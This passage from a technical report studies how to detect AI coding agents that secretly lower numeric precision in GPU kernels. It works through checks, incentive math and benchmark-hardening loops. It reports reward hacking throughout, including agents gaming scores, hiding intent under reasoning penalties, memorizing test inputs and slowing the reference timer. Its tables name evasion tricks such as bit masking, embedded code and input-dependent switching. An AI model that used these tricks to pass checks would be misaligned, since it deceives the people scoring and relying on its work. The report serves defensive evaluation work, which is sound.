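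In one case, a generated kernel passed its unit tests but lowered an AI model's score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The kernel added partial sums in whatever order the GPU finished them and rounded them directly to the output format, while the original always rounded to BF16 first. The differences were tiny, but the model ran the kernel in dozens of layers and over thousands of steps. The kernel may not have reduced precision, because rounding directly to a wider output format would keep more digits than the original did. An accuracy test like GSM8K detects any difference that affects the model's answers, not only reduced precision.

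Huang and colleagues argue that secretly lowering precision wouldn't benefit an agent in this setup, because the errors would reduce the model's accuracy. They didn't test this with a deliberate downgrade, and whether it holds probably depends on how large the downgrade is. Many neural networks work well in BF16, so replacing FP32 with TF32 in one kernel might not change the score. That kernel is acceptable if the contract only requires the model to keep its accuracy, but if the contract requires FP32, the framework test will miss the violation.

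Because the accuracy and speed tests are also separate runs, the harness should save some of the responses from the speed test and compare them with the original program's.

### Checking results in use

All these tests run before anyone relies on the kernel. For matrix products, a program can also use Freivalds' test to check each result as the kernel returns it. To check whether C equals A × B, the program draws a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr, which are equal if C is correct.

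The test takes little compute because it multiplies matrices only by vectors. It multiplies B by r, A by the result, and C by r. For 4096 × 4096 matrices, that takes about 50 million multiply-adds, compared with 69 billion for multiplying A by B.

Here is an example with small matrices, where each semicolon starts a new row:

```
A = [1 2; 3 4]        B = [5 6; 7 8]
A × B = [19 22; 43 50]
```

Suppose the kernel returns 51 instead of 50 in the last position. The program draws r = (1, −1):

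```
Br    = (5 − 6, 7 − 8)       = (−1, −1)
A(Br) = (−1 − 2, −3 − 4)     = (−3, −7)
Cr    = (19 − 22, 43 − 51)   = (−3, −8)
```

The second entries differ, so C is wrong. But a single vector can miss an error. If the kernel had returned 44 and 51 in the bottom row, both numbers would be 1 too high, and 44 − 51 would still give the correct −7. The vector (1, 1) would catch this, because the errors would add up instead of canceling. When the program picks each entry of r at random from 1 and −1, a wrong product passes at most half the time. With ten such vectors, the chance that it passes them all is at most 1 in 1,024.

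In floating-point arithmetic, even a correct kernel has rounding errors, so A(Br) and Cr won't match exactly and the test needs a threshold. Suppose the inputs are 4096 × 4096 matrices from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the program does the check itself in FP64. Each entry of the difference combines 4,096 output errors with random signs, so it is typically √4096 = 64 times as large as one error:

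| Kernel's arithmetic | Typical error in one output | Typical difference between A(Br) and Cr |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0.00006 | 0.004 |
| TF32 | 0.019 | 1.2 |
| BF16 | 0.15 | 10 |

The FP32 figure is an extrapolation from Veit's measurements on larger matrices. A threshold of 0.05 would accept genuine FP32 kernels by a wide margin and still reject a product computed entirely in TF32 or BF16. But it would miss a downgrade that affected only a few outputs in each row, because one TF32 output is off by only about 0.02. If dozens of outputs in the same row were in TF32, their combined error would usually exceed the threshold.

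Veit measured this effect by changing a single element of a correct product. The test never detected changes below the threshold. It detected between 60% and 82% of changes at the threshold, depending on the chip, and all changes of at least 1.5 times the threshold.

The test takes longer than you would expect from its operation count, because multiplying by a few vectors leaves most of the GPU's arithmetic units idle. Veit's version combines ten vectors into one thin matrix to use more of them. On an H100 in FP32, the test added 185% to the time of a 1024 × 1024 product, 8% at 4096 × 4096 and about 1% at 16,384 × 16,384. An FP64 check would take longer.

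A program that tests every product this way avoids the sampling problem. If a kernel switches to BF16 in one call in a million, the test still runs on that call, and the program can recompute the result with a trusted library. The program should draw r only after the kernel has returned C, because a kernel with access to r could return errors that cancel in the test. A harness can also use this test to check timed calls without computing a full FP64 reference for each one.

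Freivalds' test works only for matrix products and calculations that reduce to them. For an operation like softmax, the program would have to recompute a random sample of the results, and the sampling limit would apply again.

### What formal proofs cover

A formal proof can cover every allowed input before anyone runs the kernel. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write such proofs and a program called Lean to check them and reject any that are faulty. LARK first translates the kernel's code into a mathematical description, using fixed rules that experts have reviewed. It then requires proofs that the GPU's threads don't interfere with each other and that the kernel computes the same function as the PyTorch reference for every input of the declared shapes.

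With the language model GLM 5.3, LARK verified 10 of 12 single-operation kernels written in PTX. The successful proofs took an average of 315 million input tokens each, so verification is still expensive. Claude Opus 5.5 verified all five of the more complex kernels. LARK also verified 9 of 10 kernels adapted from widely used libraries, and rejected the other because two threads could access the same memory location at the same time.

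A proof like this rules out the ReLU shortcut and covers branches that no test would reach. But LARK treats every floating-point number as an exact real number, so converting it to BF16 doesn't change its value in the proof. A kernel that uses FP32 for the test shape and BF16 for every other shape could therefore pass. Zhang and colleagues state that LARK proves nothing about rounding, which is instead tested on a GPU.

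LARK also rejected all 42 deliberately faulty kernels, each with one small change such as a wrong operator or a missing barrier between threads. None of the five types of change described was a reduction in precision, so this result isn't evidence of whether LARK catches downgrades. LARK might reject a kernel that hides a downgrade by reading a floating-point number as an integer and clearing its low-order bits. Its model treats that reading as an error, so the kernel probably couldn't get a proof.

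Martínez and Sorensen had agents write kernels in Kuiper, a language for writing code together with its proof, and then translated the kernels into CUDA. They produced verified kernels for all 100 of KernelBench's single-operation problems. For 14 of these, the proof guarantees exactly the right floating-point number. For the other 86, it guarantees only that the kernel would be correct if there were no rounding, and it sets no limit on the rounding error.

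In their matrix-vector product, each output was a sum of about a million terms. A kernel that added the terms one after another differed from PyTorch by up to 53.5. When the agent switched to a more careful method of addition, the difference fell to about 0.03. Both kernels meet the same specification, although one error is more than a thousand times the other.

The 14 exact proofs rule out lost digits, but they cover operations such as ReLU and taking a maximum, which lower precision would hardly speed up. Matrix products and convolutions, which lower precision would speed up the most, are all among the 86.

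## Combining the checks

A change that hides a downgrade from one check often leaves it visible to another. For example, embedded machine code defeats a source review but still appears in a log of the modules that the GPU driver loads. A harness that runs several checks should therefore miss fewer downgrades than any one of them would alone, but it may also reject more honest work.

### Which check finds which change

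The table below is for an FP32 matrix product, under a contract that forbids rounding the inputs to a narrower format and dropping the remainders. In the first five rows, the kernel lowers its precision in every call. Held-out inputs are shapes and values that the harness picks after the agent submits the kernel. Cells marked (E) are based on experiments that tried the check on this change or a very similar one, and cells marked (A) are based on argument.

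| | Output tests | Source review | Machine-code inspection | Hardware time floor | Held-out inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Open cast** | Sometimes detects: the error may fit the tolerance (E) | Detects: the code names the format (A) | Detects: so do the instructions (E) | Sometimes detects: only if the kernel is fast enough (A) | Sometimes detects: only if the new values expose rounding (A) |
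| **Bit masking** | Sometimes detects: the bias may fit the tolerance (E) | Sometimes detects: a word search fails, but tracing the bits can work (A) | Sometimes detects: clearing bits looks like address arithmetic (A) | Sometimes detects: only if a faster unit uses the result (A) | Sometimes detects: as for an open cast (A) |
| **Inline assembly** | Sometimes detects: same error as an open cast (A) | Sometimes detects: the program may build the text at run time (A) | Detects: it compiles to the usual instructions (A) | Sometimes detects: only if fast enough (A) | Sometimes detects: as for an open cast (A) |
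| **Embedded compiled code** | Sometimes detects: same error as an open cast (A) | Misses: the arithmetic isn't readable (E) | Detects: if the harness logs every loaded module (A) | Sometimes detects: only if fast enough (A) | Sometimes detects: as for an open cast (A) |
| **Indirect library call** | Sometimes detects: TF32 can fail at 0.0001 and pass at 0.001 (E) | Sometimes detects: the setting may be outside the submission (E) | Detects: a profiler records the routine (E) and its instructions (A) | Sometimes detects: only if fast enough (A) | Sometimes detects: as for an open cast (A) |
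| **Input-dependent switching** | Misses: the tests run only the accurate branch (E) | Sometimes detects: someone has to trace every condition (E) | Sometimes detects: a profiler sees only the branches that ran (A) | Sometimes detects: only if a timed call takes the fast branch (A) | Sometimes detects: only if an input reaches the branch (E) |

Machine-code inspection detects four of the six changes, more than any other check. No check reliably detects input-dependent switching.

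Some of the (E) cells rest on little evidence. Li and colleagues tried *KernelAudit*'s output tests on 12 kernels with planted faults. The tests caught ten and missed two, one of which was specialized to particular shapes. Shah and Shrestha built 19 broken kernels, including one that added in FP16 and one that worked at only one shape. Their checks rejected all 19 and accepted the correct version. That is a good result, but even if the 19 kernels were a random sample of possible faults, it would be consistent with a miss rate of up to about 15%.

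For machine code, *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026), a paper on repairing faulty matrix products, recorded the instructions that ran on the GPU. FP16 and BF16 matrix products both appeared as HMMA instructions with FP32 totals. The time-floor column has no (E) because the most relevant published test, by Hari and colleagues, used an FP16 floor, which couldn't flag a kernel for computing in FP16.

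The same paper on matrix products points to an addition to the output tests that takes little compute. When a kernel stores a result in BF16 and converts it back to FP32, the last 16 bits are all zero. In a genuine FP32 result these bits are close to random, so about one output in 65,000 ends in 16 zeros. A result stored in FP16 ends in 13 zeros, which happens in about one in 8,000 genuine FP32 outputs. A harness can count such outputs without a reference or a tolerance. The count should catch kernels that store their output through FP16, the precision fault that KernelBench's test missed most often in the experiment by Du and colleagues. It misses kernels that round only their inputs and keep an FP32 total, and it is uninformative for outputs that are naturally round, such as whole numbers.

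### Why miss rates don't multiply

Suppose three checks each miss 20% of downgrades. If the misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a given downgrade is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

Now suppose that one common cause blinds all three checks in 10% of cases. Each check still misses 20% overall, so it must miss another 10% by itself, which is one in nine of the remaining cases. The joint miss rate is then

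10% + 90% × (1/9)³ = 10.1%

This is more than twelve times the first figure, although no single check has become any worse.

Input-dependent switching can make several checks fail together. If 10% of downgrades occur only in calls that the harness never makes, output tests, instruction counts and time floors all miss that 10%. A reference that itself runs in TF32 is another shared source of failure, because it weakens every test that uses it.

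Du and colleagues tested KernelBench's own inputs, the scaled versions from *KernelBench-Verified* and the fuzzer on 7,320 faults. Every method missed the same 643 faults, or nearly 9%. One reason is that the scaled versions change the size and sign of the numbers but never the shape of the input. If a fault affects only the last, incomplete block of a matrix, and the test's input shapes produce no incomplete block, scaling the numbers will not reveal it.

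Zhang and colleagues, who designed the scaled versions, report that about 30% of the failures exposed by negative inputs also appeared with larger or smaller inputs. They conclude that the versions catch largely different types of bug, which is a good reason to use all of them. However, the 30% figure covers only faults that at least one version caught, so it can't be used to estimate how many got past every version.

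Adding another test of the same kind may also catch very little more. In Shah and Shrestha's audit, 1,487 kernels passed the standard comparison on random inputs but failed the audit's checks. Only 14 failed the comparison but passed the checks, so adding the comparison to the checks would have caught at most 14 more kernels.

The most reliable way to find a joint miss rate is to plant known downgrades, run every check on the same set and count the downgrades that pass them all. If none of 299 planted downgrades passes every check, the joint miss rate is probably below 1% for downgrades of that kind. The set should cover every row of the table, because testing only 299 open casts would not measure how often the checks miss switching.

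### What false alarms cost

If three independent checks each reject 5% of honest kernels, and the harness rejects a kernel on any alarm, it loses

1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%

of honest work. Common causes help here, because checks that raise false alarms on the same kernels reject fewer in total.

Making each check more lenient reduces false alarms but lets more downgrades through. *MKEvolve* reports that the largest error in a correct FP32 convolution was about 0.001, while a softmax computed in BF16 was off by only about 0.00003. A single fixed tolerance loose enough for the convolution would therefore also accept the BF16 softmax.

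Setting separate tolerances for each operation catches more faulty kernels but also rejects some correct ones. Shah and Shrestha cite an experiment that set the absolute tolerance for each operation and format from the errors of correct kernels. Detection rose from 73.2% to 82.4% of 2,467 faulty cases, and false alarms rose from 0 to 20 in 1,882 correct ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common downgrades are. At the 6.4% rate that Lin and colleagues found, 1,000 submissions contain 64 downgrades and 936 other kernels. If the experiment's rates carried over, the new tolerances would catch about six more downgrades and wrongly reject about ten of the other kernels.

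A harness can also use quick checks to select kernels for a stronger test. The next table compares this approach with three simpler rules for the same 1,000 submissions, treating the other 936 kernels as honest. It assumes that three independent quick checks each miss 20% of downgrades and flag 5% of honest kernels. It also assumes that the stronger test, which might be a full trace of the arithmetic, misses 5% of downgrades and wrongly rejects 1% of honest kernels.

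| Rule | Downgrades rejected (of 64) | Honest kernels rejected (of 936) | Strong tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject on any alarm | 63 | 133 | 0 |
| Reject if at least two checks agree | 57 | 7 | 0 |
| Reject if all three agree | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Run the strong test on any alarm | 60 | 1 | 197 |

Under the first rule, two-thirds of the rejected kernels are honest. The last rule avoids nearly all of these false alarms and still catches almost as many downgrades, but it requires 197 strong tests. It also misses any downgrade that the quick checks miss. With the common cause from the earlier example, it would catch about 55 of the 64 downgrades instead of 60.

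Zhang and colleagues' audit shows the same tradeoff on real kernels. It used two language-model judges, and requiring them to agree let real errors through. Manually checking every kernel that either judge flagged would have been better, and would have meant reading only about a tenth of the kernels.

The order of the tests also matters. *KernelOPT* (2026), a system in which agents search for faster kernels, first compares the outputs at a tolerance of 0.0001. If this comparison fails, it computes a double-precision reference and measures the error relative to the size of the output. This protects correct kernels from an inaccurate reference, but a downgrade that passes the first comparison never reaches the second. The system's prompts warn against TF32 and BF16 casts, but the instructions conflict and nothing enforces them. A harness has to apply the stronger test to some kernels that passed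 the quicker ones to catch such downgrades.

The strong tests should include a random sample of the kernels that the quick checks leave unflagged. In the example above, there are 803 such kernels, so sampling 5% of them adds about 40 strong tests. Few of the sampled kernels will turn out to be downgrades, but over time the results give an estimate of how many downgrades the quick checks miss.

### KernelGuard

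In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues describe KernelGuard, their layered system for screening entries to GPU programming competitions. It is in live use on the platform described in *KernelBot*. Both people and coding agents compete there, and the evaluation code is public, so anyone can study it for weaknesses.

KernelGuard has three parts. Fixed rules, initially written by experts, check the code for known tricks. A conservative lower limit on runtime flags results faster than the hardware could produce. A language-model judge with access to tools then checks for new kinds of cheating. The judge's high-confidence findings become fixed rules, which take much less compute than the judge and are easier for a person to inspect.

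The data cover 182,798 submissions to three competitions for AMD GPUs over 32 days. Hacks made up 4,889 of 141,800 submissions (3.45%) before the team added KernelGuard and 152 of 40,998 (0.37%) afterward.

Such a large fall is very unlikely to be chance, and the simplest explanation is that participants gave up on hacks that no longer worked. But the counts include only hacks that somebody detected. Ignoring false alarms,

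detected rate = share of submissions that are hacks × share of hacks detected

The detected rate could have fallen to 0.37% because nine in ten hacks disappeared, or because participants moved to tricks that KernelGuard misses, leaving hacks as common as before but only 11% as likely to be detected. Both explanations would produce the same figures. The first seems more plausible for the known exploits, but the second could account for some of the fall.

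The submissions also aren't independent. Hari and colleagues noticed that once an agent had found an exploit, its later attempts tended to reuse it. A few participants could therefore be responsible for many of the 4,889 hacks, and in that case the rate would drop sharply if they stopped or moved to another competition.

A random sample of accepted submissions would be better evidence. If reviewers examined about 810 and found no hacks, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.37% of accepted submissions were hacks. Reviewing a sample from each period would also show whether undetected hacks had become more common.

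The results give very little information about precision. The exploits Baslak and colleagues name range from tampering with the timer to physically impossible scores. The documentation for *KernelGuard*, a public rule-based detector for competition entries, describes adjustable score thresholds, a strict mode and a way to audit the rules against human-reviewed cases. It doesn't mention number formats, although an individual rule could cover them.

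A rule against low precision would make no sense in some competitions. GPU MODE's *kernelbot-data*, a collection of roughly 110,000 kernels from two earlier AMD competitions, includes entries for an FP8 matrix product. Low precision is part of that task, so its speed floor has to use the FP8 peak rate. KernelGuard is therefore good evidence that layered checks can reduce known hacks in a live competition, but not that they can find a hidden precision downgrade.

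### One suspicious kernel from start to finish

Suppose an agent submits a kernel for the 4096 × 4096 FP32 product on an H100, under the sample contract. The kernel takes 1 millisecond, compared with the 3.81 milliseconds that the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab reports for PyTorch in FP32. The harness runs the first four steps, and a reviewer does the last two.

| Step | Result for this kernel | Verdicts possible at this step |
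|---|---|---|
| 1. Build from source, check the precision settings and log every loaded module | The code is readable, the settings are allowed and all modules are known | Unverified, if there is unreadable code or an unknown module. Reject, if the product relies on a forbidden setting |
| 2. Compare the time with the floors | Too fast for ordinary FP32, but slow enough for emulation with three TF32 products | None |
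| 3. Test the outputs, including those of randomly chosen timed calls | All outputs are within the limit | Reject, if an output exceeds the limit on an input that trusted FP32 kernels pass |
| 4. Count the instructions | About 201 million TF32 tensor-core instructions | Reject, if there are far too few for any permitted method |
| 5. Trace the arithmetic in every branch | For sums of more than 16,000 terms, the kernel drops the remainders | Reject, if a branch breaks the contract. Accept, if every branch obeys it. Unverified, if the reviewer can't tell |
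| 6. Run an input that reaches the suspicious branch | The errors are about four times the limit | Reject. If the outputs pass, the reviewer checks the trace again |

The second step can't produce a verdict because the contract allows emulation, but the reviewer now knows to look for remainders in the code.

A plain TF32 kernel would fail at the third step, because its typical error on the contract's inputs, before the scaling by powers of two, is 0.019 and the limit is about 0.0025. This kernel passes that step, and its instruction count matches three products, so a harness that stopped after four steps would accept it.

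The branch in the fifth step affects only 384 of the 16,384 permitted sum lengths, or 2.3%. If the harness picks lengths at random, all 20 tests in the contract miss the branch about 62% of the time. The reviewer finds it by reading the condition, then tests a sum of 16,384 terms. The typical error at that length is about 0.038, above the limit of 0.01.

The kernel breaks the contract, so the reviewer rejects it. The violation is only weak evidence of cheating, because the harness never times that branch and it may be left over from an earlier version. The reviewer should record the branch, the input and the measured error so that others can repeat the test.

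Some kernels will end up as "unverified", and *KernelAudit* handles them with two sensible rules: a check that can't reach a result doesn't cancel a violation that another check has established, and a tool crash doesn't count as evidence against the kernel. Li and colleagues also record the reason for each inconclusive result, so the benchmark's owner knows what to fix. The reason might be an unreadable file, an output that changes from run to run, or an input on which even the trusted kernels disagree.

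Human reviewers found defects in eight of the 19 inconclusive cases they examined from *KernelAudit*. Treating unverified kernels as probably fine would be a mistake, and so would counting them all as cheating.

### A smaller version for limited compute

Someone with one GPU and little time can still do most of the useful work on a matrix product:

1. Write down the error limit and the permitted formats.
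2. Search the source for format names, precision settings and code that loads other code. Read the matches, and refuse anything unreadable.
3. Run two inputs at the timed shape. One has random numbers centered on zero, and the other has pairs of terms that cancel except for a small remainder, like the dot product whose exact answer is 0.25. Then run random numbers at a shape chosen after submission.
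4. Compare 1,000 randomly chosen outputs from each run with FP64 results, always including those that the canceling pairs affect. For the random inputs, also count the outputs that end in 13 or more zero bits.
5. Divide the number of operations by the chip's peak rate to get the floor, and compare it with the measured time.
6. For the few kernels that win or that someone plans to use, disassemble the machine code and count the instructions in one profiled run.

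Checking only some outputs saves a lot of computation. Each output of the 4096 × 4096 product takes 4,096 multiply-adds, so 1,000 outputs take about 4 million, compared with 69 billion for the full product. An ordinary processor can compute the 1,000 outputs in well under a second. If a downgrade pushes at least 1% of outputs past the limit, the sample is almost certain to include one of them. If it pushes only 0.1% past the limit, the sample will include none of them about 37% of the time.

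Calculating the time floor takes one division, and disassembling a file doesn't require a GPU. The main demand is on the reviewer's time, so it makes sense to do the sixth step only for kernels that matter.

This version is weakest against input-dependent switching, because it tries only two shapes. If a winning kernel contains conditions that depend on its input and nobody has time to trace them, the kernel should be marked "unverified", even if it passed every test. Its owner can still use it safely by allowing only the tested shapes and checking each result with Freivalds' test.

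## Keeping the checks effective against agents that adapt

Most of the detection rates so far come from running a check on existing kernels. Once the check affects an agent's score, the agent starts to produce different kernels, and the old rate may no longer apply.

This can happen without any plan to deceive. NIST, the US standards agency, describes reward hacking as models converging on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. Training reinforces precision downgrades that a check misses, as it does other shortcuts. Repeated search has much the same effect without changing the model, because the optimizer keeps the fastest kernel that passes and builds on it. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) does describe agents that explicitly reason about fooling the grader.

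### When a downgrade pays

Under the reward that Baronio and colleagues used, 0.3 plus the speedup, an honest kernel that only matches the baseline earns 1.3. Suppose lower precision would make the kernel 2.2 times as fast as the baseline. It then earns 2.5 if the check misses it and 0 if the check catches it. If the check catches a share d of downgrades,

average score of a downgrade = 2.5 × (1 − d)

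This stays above 1.3 until d reaches 48%. If a check catches 40% of downgrades, they still score 1.5 on average and remain the better choice.

If a detected downgrade loses 2.5 points instead of scoring 0, the average becomes 2.5 × (1 − d) − 2.5 × d, and the threshold drops to 24%. The general formula is

detection rate needed = (D − H) / (D + P)

where D is the score of an undetected downgrade, H the score of an honest kernel and P the penalty. Larger speedups need much better detection:

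| Speedup from the downgrade | Detection needed with no penalty | Detection needed with a penalty of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 48% | 24% |
| 5 | 75% | 51% |
| 15 | 92% | 79% |

A very large penalty isn't a good solution, because it also applies to legitimate kernels that the check wrongly flags. If the check flags 5% of them, a penalty of 25 brings their average score slightly below zero, and the agent would do better to submit nothing.

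Penalties can also have less effect in training than the formula suggests, because the training algorithm that Baronio and colleagues used rescales each group of 16 scores. If 15 honest kernels all score 1.3 and the other kernel is a downgrade, the downgrade's score is 3.9 standard deviations above the group average if the check misses it and 3.9 below if the check catches it. The sizes of the speedup and the penalty cancel out, so training favors the downgrade on average as long as the check catches it less than half the time. Honest kernels usually differ in speed, which makes the sizes matter again, but anyone relying on a penalty should calculate how much of its effect remains after rescaling.

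Rejecting a downgraded kernel does less to prevent further downgrades when a search keeps only its best result, because the search loses only one attempt. If the check has a 90% chance of catching each of 20 different downgrades, and the chances are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one gets through.

### Why the detection rate then falls

So far d has been a fixed number, but it depends on which downgrades the agent writes. Suppose a check catches 95% of open casts and only 20% of downgrades made through library settings. With no penalty, an open cast earns 0.125 on average and a changed setting earns 2.0. In a simple model of training, each type of kernel becomes more or less common in proportion to its average score:

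| Training round | Honest kernels | Open casts | Library settings | Share of downgrades caught | Share of all submissions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 8% | 2% | 80% | 8% |
| After 1 | 96% | 0.8% | 3.3% | 35% | 1.4% |
| After 5 | 84% | Almost none | 16% | 20% | 3.2% |
| After 10 | 38% | Almost none | 62% | 20% | 12% |

The check fails even though it initially catches 80% of downgrades, far above the 48% threshold. Downgrades made by changing settings earn more than honest work from the beginning, so they spread. The check therefore has to meet the threshold for every type of downgrade the agent can produce, not just on average.

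The last column is misleading in the early rounds. After one round, the check flags far fewer submissions, which looks like success, but downgrades through library settings have become more common. KernelGuard's falling count of detected hacks is ambiguous in the same way.

Real training doesn't follow this model exactly, but similar selection has occurred with checks on a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which pressure on the reasoning made the model mention hacking less often while signs of hacking in its solutions increased. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that penalizing "bad thoughts" led models to hide their intent and didn't stop most of the misbehavior.

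A more capable model helps only partly. Baronio and colleagues switched to a stronger model, but when a task chained several operations, the model wrote kernels for simple steps such as ReLU and left the compute-heavy convolution to PyTorch. They then gave a score of 0 to any submission that used PyTorch's own operations.

### What happens in long searches

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, measured how far the visible score drifts from the real goal during a search. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) reprint it in *SpecBench*, their later study of larger programs.

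The agents worked on 43 KernelBench tasks, including activation functions, normalization and attention, for 100 steps each. They saw only each kernel's speedup when it ran by itself. The researchers then inserted each kernel into programs that train neural networks and measured whether training became faster. They counted a result as reward hacking if the kernel was faster by itself but training didn't speed up or the test failed.

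By this definition, 73.8% of the kernel results were hacks. Without any countermeasure, the rates were 70.5% for GPT-5.1-Codex, 81.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 84.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. The gap between success on the visible score and success in training grew from 26.4% of tasks after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

The definition is broad, so these aren't rates of cheating. A genuine FP32 kernel for an activation function might be 20% faster when timed alone but make no measurable difference to training, because activation functions take up little of the training time. The growth over 100 steps is more informative, since it shows that further search mostly improved the visible score.

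The paper gives changing "global precision knobs" as an example of a single-edit exploit, but it doesn't count such cases. Its held-out test could miss them. For example, turning on TF32 also speeds up training, so the kernel would count as a real improvement unless the lost precision made the test fail. To catch this, a held-out check has to measure what the contract requires.

The researchers also tested retrospection, a countermeasure in which the model reviews its search history for signs of hacking. Triggering it after every improvement lowered the hacking rate on kernels from 78.5% to 59.1%. Triggering it at random after 15% of steps lowered the rate to 61.5%, but 10% and 20% did not lower it. There is no obvious reason why only the middle value would work, so chance may explain part of the effect. On a set of programming-contest problems, triggering retrospection after every improvement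 raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%.

More search didn't solve the problem for larger programs either. In *SpecBench*, Zhao and colleagues gave agents visible tests of individual features and withheld tests that combined those features. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and this gap remained after many steps and sometimes grew. One agent wrote a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs instead of a real compiler.

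The models in the workshop paper date from late 2025, and some newer ones seem to hack less. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan (2026) reported rates between 0.7% and 9.5% for five Anthropic and OpenAI models on its new reward-hacking benchmark. Some other developers' models had much higher rates, including 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. These figures cover reward hacking in general and don't measure precision downgrades. Even a low rate isn't safe in a long search, because if each attempt had a 0.7% chance of being a hack, 100 attempts would include at least one about half the time.

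### The hacker-fixer loop

A benchmark's developers can look for weaknesses before the agents find them. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, by Zhong, Segal and colleagues (June 2026), automates this with three roles. The hacker tries to get a high score without doing the task, the fixer repairs the verifier (the program that checks and scores submissions), and the solver does the task honestly. The loop runs as follows:

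1. The solver attempts the task with the original verifier. If it fails four times, the researchers leave the task out.
2. The hacker attacks the verifier up to three times, and each new attempt can draw on a summary of the failed ones. If all three fail, the loop stops.
3. The fixer studies the successful attack and edits a copy of the verifier to block it. It can also label the attack a legitimate solution and change nothing.
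4. The solver attempts the task with the edited verifier. If it passes, the edit stays. Otherwise the loop discards the edit and shows the fixer what went wrong.
5. The hacker attacks the new version, for up to ten rounds.

Two additions help the loop find more weaknesses. The first is letting the hacker read the verifier's code. On one pooling task, the hacker noticed that the score is a ratio of two times, so slowing down the reference raises it just as speeding up the kernel does, and it obtained a reported speedup of 93,862. None of 49 attacks without access to the code used this idea.

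The shared defense pool stores verifier repairs for use across tasks. All KernelBench tasks use the same verifier code, so a repair from one task can protect the others. The final verifier for the first task, a square matrix product, used repairs from 13 other tasks and none of its own.

Zhong and colleagues ran the loop on KernelBench's 100 single-operation tasks for about a day, with Gemini 3 Flash as both hacker and fixer. They then tested the verifier for the matrix product against two stronger models. Gemini 3.1 Pro made 133 attacks based on 15 published exploits, and Gemini and Claude Opus 4.7 made 49 attacks each without hints. The table shows how many attacks succeeded and how many honest kernels the verifier accepted:

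| Verifier | Published exploits | Gemini, no hints | Claude, no hints | Honest kernels accepted (Gemini / Claude) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 61% | 98% / 90% |
| Loop without either addition | 52% | 20% | 61% | 98% / 90% |
| Loop with the pool only | 6% | 0% | 6% | 98% / 90% |
| Loop with verifier access only | 2% | 0% | 0% | 98% / 90% |
| Loop with both, before a final repair | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% / 0% |
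| Loop with both, after the repair | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% / 92% |

The fifth row shows why the solver matters. To save time on KernelBench, the researchers used the reference solution as the solver instead of a language model. The reference never uses PyTorch's standard function for compiling custom CUDA code, so the fixer got no signal when its defenses blocked that function. The resulting verifier had perfect attack rates, as any verifier that rejects everything would, but it also rejected every honest kernel in the test.

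In one round the fixer tested the function itself and narrowed the block, but later rounds copied the broad version back from the pool. After the loop ended, the researchers showed the fixer an honest kernel that failed and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. The resulting change restored the acceptance rates without letting any of the attacks through.

The drop to 0% is strong evidence that the loop can close known holes in a timing harness. But 0 successes in 49 attacks is consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%. The attackers also never learned whether an attack had worked. The researchers collected all the attacks once and scored the same submissions against each version of the verifier. An agent in training gets a score after every attempt, so it could adapt to the new verifier, which these attackers couldn't do.

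The loop was less effective on Terminal Bench, a set of more varied computer tasks. Attacks without hints fell from 39% to 17%, but the share of honest solutions accepted also fell, from 76% to 65%. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses coding agents to audit benchmarks, starting from eight recurring kinds of flaw. Both methods depend on the attacking agent finding the weakness.

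### Why the loop says little about precision

The 15 published exploits include the "partially defensible" precision downgrade, but Zhong and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it passed the correctness test with a speedup of at least 12x. They chose 12x instead of 10x to exclude a few TF32 submissions they considered inaccurate but arguably legitimate.

Many downgrades would never reach that threshold. PyTorch took 3.81 milliseconds to compute the 4096 × 4096 product on an H100, so a kernel would have to finish in 0.32 milliseconds to be 12 times faster. A plain TF32 kernel would have to run at 87% of the hardware's peak speed to do this, and a plain BF16 kernel at 44%. A BF16 kernel that was only 1.5 times faster than PyTorch would count as a failed attack even if the verifier accepted it.

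The loop had a similar blind spot while it was running, because the fixer only received attacks with a speedup of at least 10x. None of the six kinds of defense in the final verifier tests numerical accuracy. They include protecting the timer, separating the submission from the reference, and making the random inputs unpredictable. Running the two programs separately stops a submission from changing the baseline's TF32 setting to slow it down, but the submission can still use TF32.

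The honest kernel that guided the final repair was a TF32 matrix product. Accepting it is reasonable if the contract allows TF32, but if the contract requires FP32 accuracy, the repair would have made the verifier accept a violation.

The method could still work for precision if its settings were changed. An attack would count as successful if it broke the contract and ran even slightly faster than an honest kernel. The solver would submit several kinds of legitimate kernel, including ordinary FP32 and BF16x9 emulation, so that the fixer couldn't just block every cast. There seems to be no published test of this version.

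### Which remedies could last

Five remedies could help keep checks effective, but the evidence for them is uneven:

| Remedy | Intended effect | Published tests |
|---|---|---|
| Checks held out from the reward | The agent's code doesn't adapt to them | Some, for reward hacking in general |
| Secret, rotating inputs | The agent can't write code for known tests | Only together with other defenses |
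| Random deep audits | Hidden downgrades become riskier | Audits have found hacks, but there seems to be no test of deterrence for kernels |
| Rewards for disclosed precision changes | Hiding them becomes less attractive | None for precision |
| A separate low-precision track | Low-precision kernels compete with each other | Tests of speed, but not of hiding |

**Held-out checks** run after training or search and never affect the agent's score. For example, in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), the agent can read one scorer, while a separate evaluator in an isolated container recalculates the result on data the agent can't access.

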